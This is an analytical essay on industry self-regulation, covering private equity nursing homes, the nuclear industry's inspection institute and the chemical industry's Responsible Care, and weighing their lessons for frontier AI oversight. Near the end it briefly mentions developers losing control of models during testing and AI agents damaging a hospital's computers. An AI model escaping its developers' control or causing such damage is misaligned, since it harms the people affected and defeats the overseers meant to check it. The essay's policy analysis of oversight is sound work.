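In a simple before-and-after comparison, deaths during short stays and the 90 days that follow rose by 2% after the purchases. But the homes also began taking healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To get around this, the researchers used the fact that people tend to choose a home close to where they live. Whether a patient lives nearer a private equity home or another for-profit home has little to do with how ill they are, so distance works a bit like a lottery that sends similar patients to different homes. On this comparison, going to a private equity home raised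 the risk of death by 11%, or between one and two extra deaths per 100 patients.

After the purchases, nursing assistants, who do most of the everyday care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, while the homes' interest payments more than tripled. But the homes hired more registered nurses, who treat the sickest patients, and some patients may have benefited. The firms may also have chosen homes that differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Some studies of hospitals owned by private equity report more complications and others report fewer deaths, according to *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*.

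The medical evidence gives some support to limits on profit, and more to the idea that stronger financial pressure worsens the aspects of quality that are hard to see. This evidence applies only loosely to Anthropic and OpenAI, which can pay out profits and whose mistakes can harm people who aren't their customers. Nuclear and chemical companies also endanger bystanders, and both industries have tried policing themselves.

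### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it damaged public trust in every American nuclear company, including those that ran their plants well. By the end of the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because one careless operator could ruin the whole industry.

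The institute's main tool is the plant inspection, which works roughly as follows:

1. About every two years, a team of the institute's staff and experienced employees from other companies spends around two weeks at a plant, watching people work.
2. The institute grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.
3. It shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know it.
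4. The grade can affect what the plant pays for insurance. The companies jointly own an insurer that requires membership of the institute and has offered discounts for good grades.
5. If managers ignore a serious problem, the institute can go over their heads to the company's board or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

By 2000 the institute had passed its own assessments to the NRC only twice, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

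The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the institute and the regulator can reinforce each other. The institute had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left. Peer pressure alone hadn't been enough, but the institute's knowledge of the plant gave it great influence once the shutdown was costing the owner money.

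#### What the institute achieved

American reactors became far more reliable after 1979. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have generated by running at full power all year. By the early 2000s the figure was about 90%, which probably required fewer breakdowns and emergency shutdowns. The country hasn't had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island.

Rees considered the institute highly successful, and he may well be right, but its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, and later changes in electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep their reactors running. Every company that operated a reactor joined the institute, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The inspections can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered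 that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor vessel's lid. The damage had built up over years, and neither the institute's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it.

The institute's work is even harder to judge because it keeps its grades and inspection reports confidential, so that employees will speak frankly and companies will admit their mistakes. A campaign group sued for copies of reports the institute had given the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the agency to withhold them. People living near a plant therefore can't find out its grade, and outside researchers can't easily check whether plants with good grades have fewer accidents.

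A good argument for some secrecy is that engineers may be less willing to describe a near miss if newspapers will report it the next day. The arrangement is tolerable largely because the NRC does its own inspections and publishes most of the results, so the public doesn't have to rely on the industry's word alone.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the American public hardly distinguished between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash observes that trade associations tend to impose environmental codes in industries the public already distrusts. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created such a programme, called Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership.

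The programme had ten principles and more than 100 recommended management practices, but it didn't specify how much pollution a company had to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and nobody from outside had to check. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently broke the rules, but it had never done so.

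#### How King and Lenox tested it

The researchers could measure the programme's effect because a federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions publicly. They collected reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

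To add up different chemicals, King and Lenox weighted each one by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a typical plant of a given size would emit:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, based on its number of employees. The researchers estimated α, β₁ and β₂ separately for each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was based on its actual emissions minus E*. Suppose a plant emits 1,300 units when the formula predicts 1,000, and 1,200 the next year, when the formula predicts 900. It has cut its pollution but is still 300 units above the prediction, so it hasn't improved relative to similar plants.

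Companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same line of business when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's lasting characteristics, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but this test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it didn't make them improve faster.

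There are innocent explanations for part of this. Members may have measured their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than companies that missed some of their pollution. The programme might also have improved things the study didn't cover, such as worker safety.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore truthfully advertise a large reduction in pollution, even though the programme had no detectable effect. Only a comparison with non-members revealed the lack of effect.

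King and Lenox think some companies joined for protection. Membership made a dirty company look clean and let it claim after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. If so, a company's signature on a voluntary safety code is weak evidence that it is careful, because the companies with the most to hide may be the most eager to sign.

#### What the association changed

By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added mandatory security rules with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in the trade press, called the programme's move to mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping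 the programme achieve its promise. He has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible that public data and independent researchers embarrassed the industry into accepting outside checks.

### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

King and Lenox suggest that the nuclear industry's self-regulation worked better than the chemical industry's because fewer companies were involved, they competed less, and the NRC could punish those that cheated. Many nuclear companies sold electricity as regulated local monopolies, so they wouldn't lose customers by teaching each other how to run a reactor. The table compares both industries with frontier AI.

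| Condition | Nuclear power after 1979 | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | A few dozen | About 1,500, of which 160 took part | Three make most frontier models |
| Weak competition | Mostly | No | No |
| Measurable outcomes | Yes, such as emergency shutdowns | Yes, through public emissions reports | Partly; no common public record of incidents |
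| Shared liability | Yes, by law | Mainly a shared reputation | Mainly a shared reputation |
| Outside checks | Other companies' staff and the NRC | None required | Evaluators whom the companies invite; outside auditors promised by 31 December |
| Sanctions | The NRC can close a plant | Expulsion, never used | The EU can fine developers and withdraw models; California can fine them |

AI developers clearly meet only the condition about numbers. Three companies could monitor each other much more easily than 1,500 could. In 2023, several leading developers founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices, but it doesn't appear to inspect or grade its members. Competition makes such inspections awkward, because a Google team that spent two weeks inside OpenAI would also learn a lot that had nothing to do with safety.

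Disasters are rare, which makes outcomes difficult to measure, so King and Lenox counted everyday emissions instead of accidents. The closest equivalent in AI might be the number of times a developer loses control of a model during testing. OpenAI has given California's attorney general such a figure, but other companies haven't published comparable ones. Unless companies defined loss of control the same way and monitored for it similarly, the one that watched its models most closely would probably report the most incidents and look the worst.

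Nuclear companies also share the cost of accidents directly. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes every reactor owner contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant, so it has a strong reason to care how that plant is run. Frontier AI developers have no such arrangement, so Anthropic and Google would owe a hospital nothing if OpenAI's agents damaged its computers.

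AI developers share a reputation, so a bad accident at one could bring strict laws for all. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think instead of fixing the problem. An AI developer might likewise find advertising and lobbying cheaper than delaying a model.

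The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord could improve on Responsible Care's self-assessments, depending on what the companies let them see, but the Accord is voluntary. The European Commission comes closest to the NRC's role because it can examine and withdraw models.

American officials can take a model offline, as they did with the export-control directive of June 2026, but they are much less able to tell when they should. No American agency has permanent inspectors inside an AI company, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear plant, with free access to the control room.
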